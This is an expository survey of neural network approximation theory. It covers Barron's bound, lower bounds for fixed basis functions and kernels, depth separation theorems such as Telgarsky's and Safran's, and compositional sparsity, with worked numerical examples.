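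The proof draws the hidden units at random. Apart from the constant f(0), the function is an average of waves, with faster and stronger waves weighted more heavily. Each wave varies in only one direction, so a staircase along that direction can approximate it. This makes f − f(0) an average of steps, each with a height of at most 2rC. The proof draws n of these steps at random and takes their mean. At any input, the expected squared error is the variance of a single step divided by n, which is at most (2rC)²/n. At least one set of n steps must do as well as the expectation, and steep sigmoids can replace those steps. The number of inputs does not enter the calculation, just as a poll's margin of error depends on how many people are asked and hardly at all on the size of the country.

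Unlike the random features of earlier sections, these units are drawn from a distribution that depends on f. Someone who doesn't know f can't sample from that distribution, so the theorem shows that a good network exists but not how to find it.

The number of inputs can still matter through C:

| Function | Size of C |
|---|---|
| A smooth curve applied to one weighted sum, g(a·x) with a of length 1 | the same for any number of inputs |
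| The bump exp(−‖x‖²/2) in d inputs | at most √d |
| A decision tree with T nodes on d binary inputs | at most πTd |
| Most other functions that depend only on the distance from a point | typically exponential in d |

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A single step unit can compute a majority vote over many binary inputs, but Barron notes that this function is outside the class of binary functions for which he bounds C by a polynomial in d.

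Barron also shows that adding units one at a time can achieve the 1/n rate, provided each round rescales the existing sum. This resembles boosting with readjustment. But the search for each new unit may have several local minima, and Barron knew of no algorithm that provably found accurate networks in time polynomial in the number of inputs.

### The limit for fixed basis functions

Now choose n basis functions before seeing f, and adjust only their weights. On the unit cube, Barron proves that for some function with the same value of C, the squared error is at least a constant times

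(C/d)² n^(−2/d)

This is true of any n fixed functions, including polynomials, splines and any nobody has thought of yet. The worst-case error under the best choice of n fixed functions is called the Kolmogorov width of the class. The table shows how many times more terms each bound requires to cut squared error tenfold.

| Inputs | Adjustable units | Fixed basis functions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
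| 4 | 10 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 100,000 |
| 20 | 10 | 10¹⁰ |

Learned basis functions have the advantage when there are three or more inputs. The rates are worst-case, so a particular function may be easy for both methods to approximate. If the function is smoother, fixed basis functions can also reach the 1/n rate, but Barron points out that the usual expansions need exponentially many terms before they do.

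Hsu (2025), in *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation*, gives a short proof of the idea behind the lower bound. Write ⟨f, g⟩ for the average of f(x)g(x) over the inputs. Take N target functions φ₁, …, φ_N that are orthonormal, meaning that the average square of each is 1 and the average product of any two is 0. Suppose the fixed basis functions span a space of dimension r, and let u₁, …, u_r be orthonormal functions with the same span. The best approximation to φᵢ then has squared error

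1 − Σₖ ⟨uₖ, φᵢ⟩²

Averaging over all N targets gives

ε = 1 − (1/N) Σₖ Σᵢ ⟨uₖ, φᵢ⟩²

For a fixed k, the sum over i is the part of uₖ's squared length that lies along the targets, so it is at most 1. There are r such sums, and therefore

ε ≥ 1 − r/N, or r ≥ (1 − ε)N

Each fixed function has only one unit of squared length to divide among all the targets, so a function that matches one target perfectly contributes nothing to the others.

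Waves provide many orthonormal targets. Let 20 inputs vary uniformly between 0 and 1, and consider cos(2πk·x), where k is a list of 20 non-negative whole numbers that sum to between 1 and 5. There are 53,129 such waves, and multiplying each by √2 makes them orthonormal. Any 26,564 fixed basis functions therefore miss, on average, at least half of a wave's squared size. But a network with 100 step-shaped units can approximate any one of these waves with an error below 1% of its squared size. The wave goes through at most five periods along its direction, and 20 steps per period are enough. The network needs so few units because they are fitted to one wave, while the same fixed functions must approximate all of them.

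Raising the limit on the sum from 5 to 10 increases the number of waves to 30 million. For the same C, a wave with twice the frequency has half the amplitude, so cutting the squared error to a quarter requires hundreds of times as many fixed functions. At very high frequencies this factor approaches 2²⁰, about a million, which matches the rate n^(−2/d) for 20 inputs.

Wu and Long (2021), in *A spectral-based analysis of the separation...*, extended the result to ReLU units. When inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, the squared error from n fixed functions falls no faster than n^(−3/(d−1)), apart from a factor polynomial in d. At that rate, with d = 20, cutting the error tenfold takes about two million times as many functions, even if the targets are single ReLU units pointing in different directions.

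Wu and Long find that fixed polynomials do about as well as the network when the activation function is smooth and the inner weight vectors are short. Short weight vectors keep each weighted sum within a narrow range, where a smooth curve is almost a low-degree polynomial. Sigmoid-like units regain their advantage when the length of the weight vectors grows as a large enough power of the number of inputs. A ReLU has the same sharp bend at every scale, so its advantage doesn't depend on that length.

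### What the limit means for kernels

This limit also applies to kernels, even though a Gaussian kernel corresponds to infinitely many features. By the representer theorem, the fitted function is Σ αᵢK(xᵢ, x), a weighted sum of n functions for n training examples, and the labels affect only the weights. Hsu therefore applies the bound with r equal to n, so the limit on the number of features becomes a limit on the number of examples.

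Parities are a natural test. With inputs coded as ±1, the parity of a group of inputs is their product. The XOR classifier −x₁x₂ is an example, up to sign. If all input combinations are equally likely, different parities are orthonormal, because the square of a parity is always 1 and the product of two different parities is the product of the inputs that belong to only one of them, which averages 0.

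There are 230,300 ways to choose four inputs out of 50. To learn every one of these parities with a mean squared error of at most 0.1, a kernel method needs at least

0.9 × 230,300 = 207,270 examples

Predicting 0 everywhere gives an error of 1. With 20,000 examples, any kernel still has an average error of at least 0.91 over all the parities, no matter how its weights are tuned.

The examples contain far more information than the kernel can use. A wrong parity agrees with each random label half the time, so after 30 noise-free examples the expected number of wrong candidates that fit every label is 230,299/2³⁰, or about 0.0002. Trying every candidate would therefore almost certainly find the right one.

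Choosing the training inputs doesn't help a kernel method either. Suppose we ask for the label when all 50 inputs are 1, then for the labels after changing each input in turn. The label flips exactly when the changed input belongs to the parity, so 51 labels are enough to identify the parity. A kernel method given the same 51 examples can still produce only weighted sums of 51 functions. Hsu observes that kernels can't exploit such questions the way other efficient algorithms can.

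The bound applies to a kernel that must work for every choice of four inputs. Someone who already knew the right four could build a kernel from the product of those inputs and learn the parity immediately. The bound also doesn't by itself show that a trained network would do better than a kernel.

### A single hidden unit

To show that training gives networks an advantage, one has to prove that gradient descent finds the features. Ghorbani and colleagues compare learned and fixed features in the simplest case, a network with a single hidden unit. The labels are σ(w·x) plus noise, where w is an unknown unit vector and the input x, which has d coordinates, is uniformly distributed on a sphere of radius √d.

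Ghorbani and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, under some technical conditions on σ, gradient descent on a single unit can learn this function from a number of examples proportional to d log d. The error is then of order (d log d)/n.

The competing kernels, including the Gaussian kernel and the neural tangent kernels of ordinary fully connected networks, are rotation-invariant, so rotating all the inputs together leaves their values unchanged. Ghorbani and colleagues prove that when n lies well between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), such a kernel can learn at most the part of the target that a polynomial of degree ℓ can represent. The kernel treats all directions alike, so it has to learn the coefficients of all the polynomial terms before it can single out w.

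The table applies their formula to two units in the limit of many inputs. The S-shaped unit is the cumulative normal curve. The last two columns give the smallest share of the target's variance that the kernel leaves unexplained.

| Number of examples | With 100 inputs | Highest degree learned | ReLU unit | S-shaped unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| between d and d² | 100 to 10,000 | 1 | 27% | 4.5% |
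| between d² and d³ | 10,000 to 1 million | 2 | 3.3% | 4.5% |
| between d³ and d⁴ | 1 million to 100 million | 3 | 3.3% | 0.5% |

The kernel's error stays above zero when the number of examples grows as any fixed power of d, but it can be small. A smooth unit is close to a straight line, so the kernel does well on it from the beginning. The gap is much larger for a target with no low-degree part, such as x₁³ − 3x₁. On that target, the kernel does no better than a constant prediction until the number of examples approaches d³.

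Ghorbani and colleagues saw similar failures in simulations with up to 100 inputs. One target was the sum of the squares of half the inputs minus the sum of the squares of the other half. Regression on random ReLU features did no better than predicting a constant. Features from the derivatives of an untrained network did better on this target but failed on a cubic one. A network with its units aligned to the individual inputs had a much lower error on the cubic, but the researchers had used their knowledge of the target to choose those directions.

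A large number of inputs is not essential to the advantage. Suzuki and Akiyama (2020), in *Benefit of Deep Learning with Non-Convex Noisy Gradient Descent*, compare networks with every method whose predictions are linear in the labels:

f(x) = Σ yᵢφᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ, x)

Linear estimators, whose predictions are linear in the training outputs, include kernel ridge regression with any fixed kernel and nearest-neighbour averages. For targets generated by a suitable two-layer network, gradient descent with added noise can provably have a faster worst-case rate than the best linear estimator, even when the number of input variables stays fixed. The proof relies on smooth activations and on output scales that shrink from one hidden unit to the next.

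### The objection about input distributions

All these lower bounds assume a particular distribution of inputs, such as a uniform one on a cube or a sphere, and the results can depend on that choice. Karchmer and Malach (2025) note in *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent* that parities are extremely hard for gradient descent to learn on uniform inputs but much easier on biased ones.

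Suppose each independent ±1 input equals 1 with probability 3/4, so its mean is 1/2, and the label is the product of four of the inputs. Each of those four has a covariance of 1/8 − 1/32 = 3/32 with the label, while every other input has a covariance of 0. This difference gives gradient descent a signal for finding each relevant input. With uniform inputs, all these covariances are 0.

Networks may therefore beat fixed features only when the input distribution suits them. A stricter test requires one algorithm to learn every function in a class under every input distribution. *Is the Power of Deep Learning over Linear Models Inherently Distribution Dependent?* (Feldman, Kamath and Srebro, 2026) poses the open problem of whether a linear model can also learn the class whenever gradient descent on a reasonable network passes this test.

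An earlier result gave some reason to expect a yes. Karchmer and Malach had proved that if stochastic gradient descent learns a class of functions under every distribution, then for any chosen way of drawing a target from the class, random features can approximate the target 99% of the time. The random features may depend on how targets are drawn. For a fixed numerical precision, the number of features needed is polynomial in the number of training steps and parameters.

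The open problem measures linear models by dimension complexity, the smallest number of fixed features for which every function in the class is the sign of some weighted sum of those features, with no errors on any input. This requirement is stricter than approximating most functions in the class, so the answer could be different for approximation.

### A class that networks can learn under any distribution

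Patel found a suitable class in *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity* (September 2026). Each function in the class takes m blocks of m² binary inputs. Every block has a rule that requires some of its inputs to be 1 and others to be 0, and the label is positive if at least one block satisfies its rule. The learner knows the blocks but not the rules. An earlier result of Alexander Razborov and Alexander Sherstov implies that the dimension complexity of this class is at least 2^(cm) for some constant c > 0.

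Patel's learner uses statistical queries. It asks for the average of some function of inputs and labels, instead of seeing examples, and receives an answer that may be off by a small tolerance. Gradients are averages of this kind, so theorists often use the statistical-query model as a stand-in for gradient training.

The algorithm learns a weak rule and then boosts it. Suppose positive and negative labels are about equally common. Each positive example satisfies the rule of at least one of the m blocks, so some block's rule holds for at least about 1/(3m) of all inputs. The label is positive whenever that rule holds, so predicting with this rule alone beats guessing by at least 1/(5m). An existing algorithm can find a predictor for the block that is nearly as good, and boosting combines many such predictors until the error is at most 1%. This takes about 2^(m^(2/3)) queries, ignoring logarithmic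 factors in the exponent, which is far fewer than 2^(cm) for large enough m.

This answered the question for statistical queries, but not for network training. In October 2026, Barzilai (2026), in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, showed that a two-layer ReLU network can learn the same class. Each hidden unit is connected to only one block. It receives every input in the block together with its opposite, so an input of 1 becomes the pair (1, 0). Training has two stages:

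1. Take one gradient step on the hidden layer. For each example in the batch, add separate random noise to the constant inside each hidden unit before computing the gradient. Then use only the signs of the derivatives, moving each hidden weight and constant by 1 in the direction that lowers the loss, or leaving it alone if its derivative is 0.
2. Remove the noise, freeze the hidden layer and train the output weights by stochastic gradient descent. This problem is convex.

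A single step can produce a useful feature. For example, suppose a block has three inputs a, b and c, and its rule requires a = 1 and b = 1. The noise makes one hidden unit active on only two examples in the batch, (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), and the unit starts with a positive output weight. Both labels are positive, so the step adds 1 to the weights for a, b, c and "not c", the entries that equal 1 in at least one of the two examples. The weights for "not a" and "not b" keep their small starting values.

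| New input (a, b, c) | Entries equal to 1 | Weighted sum, ignoring small weights and the constant | Broken conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | a, b, not c | 3 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 1) | a, not b, c | 2 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | not a, not b, c | 1 | 2 |

The weighted sum is now 3 minus the number of broken conditions. One step has turned a unit with random weights into a counter for a rule that nobody supplied. If the unit had been active only on (1, 1, 0), it would also have counted c = 1 as a broken condition, so what it learns depends on which combination of examples activates it. Useful combinations are rare, so the network needs a huge number of units to make sure some occur.

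The second stage combines counters with different constants into a function for each block that is close to 1 when no condition is broken and close to 0 otherwise. Barzilai first uses a cutoff r to discard inputs with too many apparent violations. Apart from logarithmic factors, finding suitable counters adds m²/r to the logarithm of the required width, and separating zero violations from one or more adds √r. Setting r to m^(4/3) makes both terms equal to m^(2/3). The total training time is at most

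exp(O(m^(2/3) log²(m/ε)))

for an error of ε under any input distribution, while the number of fixed features still grows at least as fast as 2^(cm). The gap eventually exceeds any polynomial in the training time.

The result settles a question of principle, but the class is not practical. If we set the unknown constants in both bounds to 1 and aim for an error of 1%, the bound on training time falls below the bound on fixed features only when there are hundreds of millions of blocks. The result also requires knowing which inputs belong to which block. Barzilai leaves open whether ordinary stochastic gradient descent, without the added noise, could achieve something similar.

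Karchmer and Malach's theorem also limits such results. When the kind of gradient descent they study learns a class of functions under every input distribution, a network can outperform random features only by representing functions exactly or by handling the small share of functions that the features miss. A network can have a larger advantage on a specific input distribution, where the theorem doesn't apply.

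### What stays hard for networks

A problem that is hard for fixed features may also be hard for a network. The class of all parities of d inputs has dimension complexity exponential in d, and gradient descent can't learn it efficiently either.

The inequality behind the dimension bound helps explain this. At given starting weights, the derivative of the network's output with respect to any one weight is a function of the inputs. The gradient depends on which parity produced the labels only through the inner product of that function with the parity. The squares of these inner products, summed over all N candidate parities, can't exceed the function's squared length, so a typical inner product is at most 1/√N times the function's length. For parities of four inputs out of 50, this factor is about 0.002, which training on many examples can detect. For parities of 25 inputs out of 50, it is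 about 10⁻⁷, so the gradient is nearly the same whichever parity is correct.

An algorithm that uses the structure of parities can learn them easily when there is no noise. With inputs and labels coded as 0 and 1, each example is a linear equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and Gaussian elimination can solve the equations once there are slightly more than d of them. Barzilai notes that theorists have designed networks that simulate this calculation during training, but these networks are highly specialised.

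*Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks* shows that the difficulty extends even to normally distributed inputs, where gradient methods generally struggle to learn periodic functions of one weighted sum. One example is the target cos(w·x), where the inputs are independent standard normals and w is a long vector. If the network currently computes cos(v·x), and v − w has length 5, the correlation between the two waves is only about e^(−12.5), or four in a million, so moving v slightly towards w hardly changes the loss. A modest number of hidden units can represent such a wave, as in the example with 20 inputs, but the gradient gives almost no information about the wave's direction until v is close to w.

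## What more layers can do that one cannot

Barron's theorem and most of the comparisons with fixed features concern networks with one hidden layer. With enough units, one layer can approximate any continuous function, so more layers don't expand the set of functions a network can approximate. But they can reduce the number of units it needs, in some cases from more than any computer could store to a few hundred.

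### Folding an interval

A function of one input shows how this works. The tent map is

T(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − ½)

Between 0 and 1, the tent function T rises from 0 to a peak of 1 at x = ½ and then falls back to 0. Suppose we feed its output into another copy of T. As x moves from 0 to ½, T(x) covers the whole range from 0 to 1, so T(T(x)) traces a complete tent. As x moves from ½ to 1, T(x) covers the same range backwards, so T(T(x)) traces a second tent. Each further composition doubles the number of peaks.

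| x | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 5/8 | 3/4 | 7/8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T(x) | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| T(T(x)) | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| T(T(T(x))) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Applying the tent function ten times gives a graph with 512 peaks and 1,024 straight pieces. The deep network does this with ten hidden layers of two units each, or 20 units in all. It needs no extra layers between tents because the weighted sum that ends one tent merges into the weights that start the next. In a network with a single hidden layer, each unit bends the graph at only one point, so producing the 1,023 bends between the pieces takes at least 1,023 units.

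Stacking layers multiplies the bends that the units in each layer add. A hidden layer of m units can add at most m bends to each straight piece it receives, so it multiplies the number of pieces by at most m + 1. The same multiplication works at intermediate depths. For example, a layer of 32 units can make a zigzag with 32 pieces, and feeding that zigzag into a copy of itself gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 pieces from 64 units. The networks in the table also divide the work evenly among their layers.

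| Hidden layers | Units for 1,024 pieces | Units for 2¹⁰⁰ pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | about 10³⁰ |
| 2 | 64 | about 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| 10 | 20 | 10,240 |
| 100 | | 200 |

Adding a second layer already achieves most of the reduction in units for the smaller zigzag, but a network with any small fixed number of layers still needs a huge number of units for the larger one.

### Telgarsky's theorem

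Few applications need an exact copy of a zigzag, so the comparison should allow for errors. In 2016 Matus Telgarsky did this by counting how often a function crosses the height ½. The tent map composed ten times crosses it 1,024 times, once on each piece. Between two neighboring crossings, it forms a triangle above or below ½ with a base of 1/1,024, a height of ½ and an area of 1/4,096. An approximation with few pieces crosses ½ only a few times, so for about half of the triangles it lies on the opposite side of ½. Each of these roughly 512 triangles adds at least its own area to the error, which makes the mean absolute error at least about 1/8.

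Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, give the general result. For every k, some ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units computes a function that no ReLU network with at most k layers and 2ᵏ units can approximate with a mean absolute error below 1/64. This function is the tent map composed k³ + 4 times. It needs that many compositions because a network with k layers and 2ᵏ units can produce up to roughly 2 to the power k² linear pieces. The lower bound also covers certain convolutional networks and sums of boosted decision trees.

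With k = 20, the deep network has 16,008 layers and 24,012 units, while a 20-layer network needs more than a million units. For k up to 12, however, the deep network has more units than the limit of 2ᵏ set for the shallower networks, so the theorem shows a reduction in units only for k above 12.

The target also has a slope of 1,024 after ten compositions, so changing x by a thousandth can take the output from 0 to 1. Anyone learning it from data would have to measure x more precisely than that to see any pattern.

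### One hidden layer against two

Telgarsky's deep networks get deeper as the task gets harder. In the same year, Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir showed that a single extra layer can exponentially reduce the network size needed when there are many inputs. Safran (2026) explains in *Every Layer Counts* that their target function depends almost entirely on the input's distance from the origin, ‖x‖, and oscillates as that distance changes.

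Two hidden layers can approximate such a function easily. The first layer approximates xᵢ² for each input, these squares sum to ‖x‖², and the second layer computes the oscillation from that sum. Each layer only has to approximate functions of one variable, so the number of units needed grows polynomially with the number of inputs d.

A network with one hidden layer cannot compute ‖x‖² first and reuse it. Each of its units varies in only one direction, so the frequencies in the unit's Fourier transform all lie on one line. The target has frequencies in every direction, and in high dimensions it takes exponentially many lines to come close to most of them. This agrees with the earlier finding that Barron's constant C is typically exponential in d for functions of distance.

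The separation depends on where the inputs lie. Eldan and Shamir used a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a small but significant share of inputs falls very far out. Safran cites a proof by Daniel Hsu and colleagues that one hidden layer of polynomial width can approximate any function of bounded slope to any fixed accuracy when the inputs are spread evenly over the cube from −1 to 1.

### A saving at every depth

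For ten years nobody could prove an exponential separation between two fixed depths once the shallower network had more than one hidden layer. Safran did so in August 2026, for every pair of adjacent depths. His depth is the number of hidden layers plus one, so a depth-2 network has one hidden layer. For every k ≥ 2 and d ≥ 2 there is a function of d inputs, with values between 0 and 1, such that:

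- a network of depth k + 1 computes it exactly with at most Cd⁴ units per layer, where C is a constant
- any network of depth k with at most 2ᵈ/(2d(k − 1)) units per layer has a mean squared error of at least 1/24, whatever its weights

With 50 inputs and k = 3, two hidden layers of 5.6 trillion units each would not be enough, while three hidden layers need a constant times 6.25 million units. Predicting the mean everywhere gives an error of 1/12, so a network that is too narrow, with an error of at least 1/24, explains at most half of the target's variance.

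The construction begins with a tent function of one input, placed inside a cube. No linear function can approximate it with an error below 1/12. An extra hidden layer makes 2ᵈ small copies of the cube, one near each corner of a larger cube. The output of a hidden unit in the first layer bends along a flat surface, and if the copies sat exactly at the corners, one surface could cut through half of them. Safran shifts the copies slightly and makes them so small that no flat surface can cut more than d of them.

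A first layer of w units can therefore bend inside at most wd copies. In every other copy, each unit is either on throughout or off throughout, so the layer is linear there and merges with the next one. What remains is a network with one layer fewer, facing the function from the previous stage. Repeating the argument k − 1 times leaves a linear function trying to fit a tent, and an error of at least

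(1/12)(1 − wd/2ᵈ)ᵏ⁻¹

At the maximum width in the theorem, this is at least 1/24.

Keeping the copies apart in this way makes them exponentially small and the function inside them exponentially steep. Safran stretches the input space until the slope is at most 1, which moves all the inputs to a distance of at least 2 to the power c(k − 1)d³ from the origin, for some constant c > 0. Shrinking the space again would bring the inputs closer but make the function steep again, as in the tent map. Real data do not look like this, so the theorem shows what depth can do in principle rather than its effect on ordinary data.

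### Why ordinary inputs lead to open problems

Removing the exponential distance would be more than a technical improvement, because ReLU networks are closely related to threshold circuits. These are networks with binary inputs whose units output 1 if a weighted sum reaches some threshold and 0 otherwise. Krishnan and Mossel (2026), in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, show the connection with two ReLU units:

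ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z)

For whole numbers z, this equals 1 when z is at least 0 and 0 when z is negative, so it acts as a threshold unit. Any small threshold circuit can therefore be converted into a small ReLU network of about twice the depth. A proof that no small ReLU network of fixed depth can compute some explicit yes-or-no function would also show that no small threshold circuit of fixed depth can compute it. Complexity theorists have been trying to prove such a result about threshold circuits for decades.

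Gal Vardi and Ohad Shamir extended the connection to functions with real inputs and outputs, provided that nearly all inputs lie within a polynomial distance of the origin and some other regularity conditions hold. Safran describes what would follow from an exponential separation under those conditions, using the same count of depth:

| Depth of the ReLU networks that fail | What it would imply for threshold circuits |
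|---|---|
| 3 | no major new result, as far as Safran knows |
| 4 | some larger fixed depth beats depth 2 with arbitrary weights, an open problem |
| 5 | some larger fixed depth beats depth 3, an open problem |
| 6 or more | some larger fixed depth beats depth 4 or more, where most known proof methods probably cannot work |

The obstacle in the last row comes from Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich, who showed that most known methods for proving such limits would also give an efficient way to tell pseudorandom functions from random ones. Threshold circuits of depth 4 can compute functions that cryptographers believe to be pseudorandom. If they are right, those methods cannot prove limits on such circuits. Safran suggests trying to separate depth 4 from depth 3 first, because that case avoids the obstacle.

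It is easier to prove that a function needs more layers when the network must compute it exactly. Safran also constructs a function on the cube [−1, 1]ᵈ whose slope is at most 2√d. A depth-4 network computes it with width polynomial in d, while a depth-3 network that matches it exactly needs at least 2ᵈ⁻¹/d units in its first layer. This result does not rule out a small depth-3 network that approximates the function very closely.

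Krishnan and Mossel give an example in which the depth needed depends on whether the answer must be exact. Their function assigns a different prime to each of n binary inputs and multiplies the square roots of the primes whose inputs equal 1. For three inputs with the primes 2, 3 and 5, the possible outputs are 1, √2, √3, √5, √6, √10, √15 and √30, and none of these is a sum of rational multiples of the others. A ReLU network's output is a sum over paths, and each path contributes either a fixed product of weights or nothing. Producing all 2ⁿ outputs exactly therefore takes at least 2ⁿ paths, which a narrow network can have only if it is deep. But if a rounded answer is acceptable, a threshold circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size can compute the function to any polynomial number of binary digits.

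### Functions built from small steps

The targets in these theorems are artificial, but Tomaso Poggio and several co-authors have proposed a more natural reason for depth. In *Position*, Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) call a function compositionally sparse if it is a composition of at most polynomially many simpler functions, each depending on only a few variables.

The product of eight numbers is an example:

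((x₁x₂)(x₃x₄))((x₅x₆)(x₇x₈))

This tree has three levels and seven multiplications. Each multiplication needs only two functions of one variable, both squares, because ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²)/4, so the tree needs 14 squares. The formula without intermediate products adds up 128 eighth powers of sums such as x₁ + x₂ − x₃ + … + x₈.

The general comparison uses the number of trainable parameters needed for an accuracy of ε. Danhofer and colleagues give a growth rate of ε⁻ᵈ for one hidden layer and dε⁻² for a deep network whose connections follow a tree with two inputs at each step. With the unknown constants left out, an accuracy of 0.1 gives:

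| Inputs | One hidden layer | Matching deep network |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 200 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 400 |
| 8 | 100 million | 800 |
| 16 | 10¹⁶ | 1,600 |

The deep network escapes the curse of dimensionality because it only has to approximate functions of two variables. *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025) gives the general rate as sε^(−k/r), where s is the number of steps, k is the number of variables in each step and r measures the smoothness of the steps. Smoothness also helps the shallow network. With r = 2, its rate for eight inputs falls from 100 million to 10,000, and the deep network's falls from about 800 to 80.

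Errors in early steps pass through all the later ones, which can limit the benefit. If each of L successive steps has an error of ε and can magnify incoming errors by a factor of K, the total error is at most LKᴸ⁻¹ε. For ten steps, this bound is 10ε with K = 1, but it is 5,120ε with K = 2, as in the tent map.

The figures for one hidden layer are also worst cases. For example, the sum x₁ + x₂ + … + x₈ is compositionally sparse too, and linear regression fits it with nine weights. A sparse decomposition guarantees that a small deep network exists, but it doesn't rule out a small shallow one.

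### Does every computable function have this form?

Danhofer and colleagues prove that every function computable in a number of steps polynomial in the size of its input is compositionally sparse. At each step, a computer changes only a few symbols according to a simple rule, so one can unroll the whole calculation into a circuit of logic gates. Poggio's version of the proof uses gates with at most three inputs and replaces each with a ReLU network of constant size, which produces a deep network of polynomial size that computes the function to any chosen number of binary digits.

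This makes compositional sparsity a very broad property, which weakens it as an explanation for the success of deep learning. It covers recognising faces, if a computer can do that efficiently, but also encryption, on which learning from examples ought to fail. The steps in the proof are operations on bits, and their number depends on the program's running time, so they need not resemble the few smooth steps that produced the 800 in the table.

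A small network can represent some functions that gradient descent cannot learn efficiently. One example is the parity of 25 inputs chosen from 50. A tree of 24 XORs computes it, and building the tree from the two-unit XOR network at the beginning of the report takes 51 hidden units in five layers, including three units that pass a value on unchanged. A single layer of 25 units is also enough, because the answer depends only on how many of the 25 inputs equal 1. But gradient descent cannot find either network efficiently if nobody knows which 25 inputs matter. This difficulty is separate from vanishing gradients, since it affects the shallow network as well.

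Other algorithms can learn noise-free parities, but Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 result by Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali that if one-way functions exist, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all circuits of a certain polynomial size from examples. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and modern cryptography assumes they exist.

### Deep functions that can be learned

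The positive results concern functions that give the learner some evidence at every stage. A staircase function, with inputs coded as ±1, is a typical case:

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + …

Training can find x₁ first and then add one input at a time, as greedy trees do on similar functions. Danhofer and colleagues cite a proof by Emmanuel Abbe and co-authors that stochastic gradient descent learns such functions in polynomial time when it trains one layer at a time on a network designed for them. The term x₁x₂x₃ is much harder to find when it is the only term.

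Showing the learner the intermediate results also helps. If there are training data for every small step, the learner can fit each step separately, and the parity of 25 inputs becomes 24 easy XOR problems. Danhofer and colleagues conjecture that language models benefit this way when they write out their reasoning, because each written step depends on only a little of what came before.

It is unclear how often ordinary training discovers such steps without help. According to Danhofer and colleagues, stochastic gradient descent can recover which inputs matter, but it is not known whether it also recovers the hidden intermediate functions. Most proofs cover only two-layer networks or restricted three-layer ones, and many assume that the layers are trained separately. Small changes in the assumptions, such as whether training can reuse examples, can change the number of examples required.

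Other research addresses how many examples are enough if one can find the best-fitting network. Older results required fewer parameters than examples, which rules out most modern networks. *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (Huang, Rosasco and colleagues, 2026) limits the size of the weights instead. It requires the product of the norms of all the layers' weight matrices, adjusted for the constants, to stay below a limit K. The network can then be as wide as one likes. A larger K lets the network approximate the target more closely but makes it easier to fit noise, and the best K grows with the number of examples n.

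Their error bound depends on the number of inputs to each step instead of the total number. For a binary tree, the exponent depends on the total only through its logarithm. The table below applies the formulas to eight inputs, assuming steps of bounded slope but no further smoothness. The error is the squared error beyond that of the best possible prediction, and the third column omits logarithmic factors.

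| Guarantee | Error bound proportional to | Data needed to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Classical rate, no compositional structure | n^(−1/5) | 32 times as much |
| Binary tree, limited number of parameters | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as much |
| Binary tree, limited size of weights | n^(−1/20) | about a million times as much |
| No structure, limited size of weights | n^(−1/39) | about 550 billion times as much |

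Compositional structure greatly improves the bound for networks with limited weights, but with eight inputs that bound is still worse than the classical one, which assumes no such structure. It becomes better only at roughly 80 inputs or more. Huang and colleagues don't know whether their rates are the best possible, so real networks may do much better. The guarantee also applies only to the allowed network with the lowest training error, and gradient descent may not find that network.

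### A representer theorem for deep networks

For kernels, the representer theorem reduces a search over infinitely many features to finding one coefficient per training example. Parhi and Nowak provide a counterpart for deep ReLU networks in *Compositional Function Spaces for Deep Learning* (2026), a revised version of a 2022 paper.

The analysis begins with one hidden layer and a penalty on roughness. With one input, the penalty is the sum of the absolute changes in slope. For the five points used throughout, the hinge (x − 2)₊ has a penalty of 1. The other exact fit, 2(x − 2.5)₊ − (x − 3)₊, has a penalty of 3, so minimizing the penalty favors the single hinge. Ridge regression on the bends squares each change in slope, so splitting one large bend into several small ones lowers the penalty. With absolute values, splitting a bend does not lower the penalty, and solutions with few bends exist.

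With several inputs, a unit with output weight v and input weights w adds |v|‖w‖ to the penalty, while a linear term adds nothing. Among all functions with a finite penalty that pass through N data points, at least one with the lowest penalty is a network with at most N hidden units and a linear skip connection. Unlike the kernel functions K(xᵢ, x), which are fixed by the training inputs, these units have directions and knots that depend on the labels.

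The roughness penalty is closely related to weight decay, the common practice of penalising the sum of squared weights. Doubling w and halving v leaves a ReLU network's output unchanged, so training can balance the two weights without affecting the fit. Half the sum of squares is about 32 when v = 8 and w = ½, but it falls to 4, which equals |v||w|, when v = w = 2. Weight decay and the roughness penalty therefore agree at the minimum.

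Parhi and Nowak write a deep network's function as a composition f⁽ᴸ⁾(…f⁽¹⁾(x)) and add up the penalties of its parts. They prove that if the resulting optimization problem has a solution, it has one that is a deep ReLU network with skip connections. With N training examples, if part ℓ passes on d_ℓ numbers, its hidden layer needs at most N² or Nd_ℓ units, whichever is smaller. For 1,000 examples and 50 numbers passed on, the limit is 50,000 units.

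To prove this, take any solution and record the values that each part receives and produces for the N examples. Each part must have the lowest possible penalty among all functions that turn those inputs into those outputs, since otherwise a function with a lower penalty could replace it. The result for one hidden layer then gives a finite network for every part. With several outputs, the penalty is also lower when they share units. One unit with output weights 3 and 4 has a penalty of √(3² + 4²) = 5 times ‖w‖, while two separate copies, one for each output, would have a total penalty of 7 times ‖w‖.

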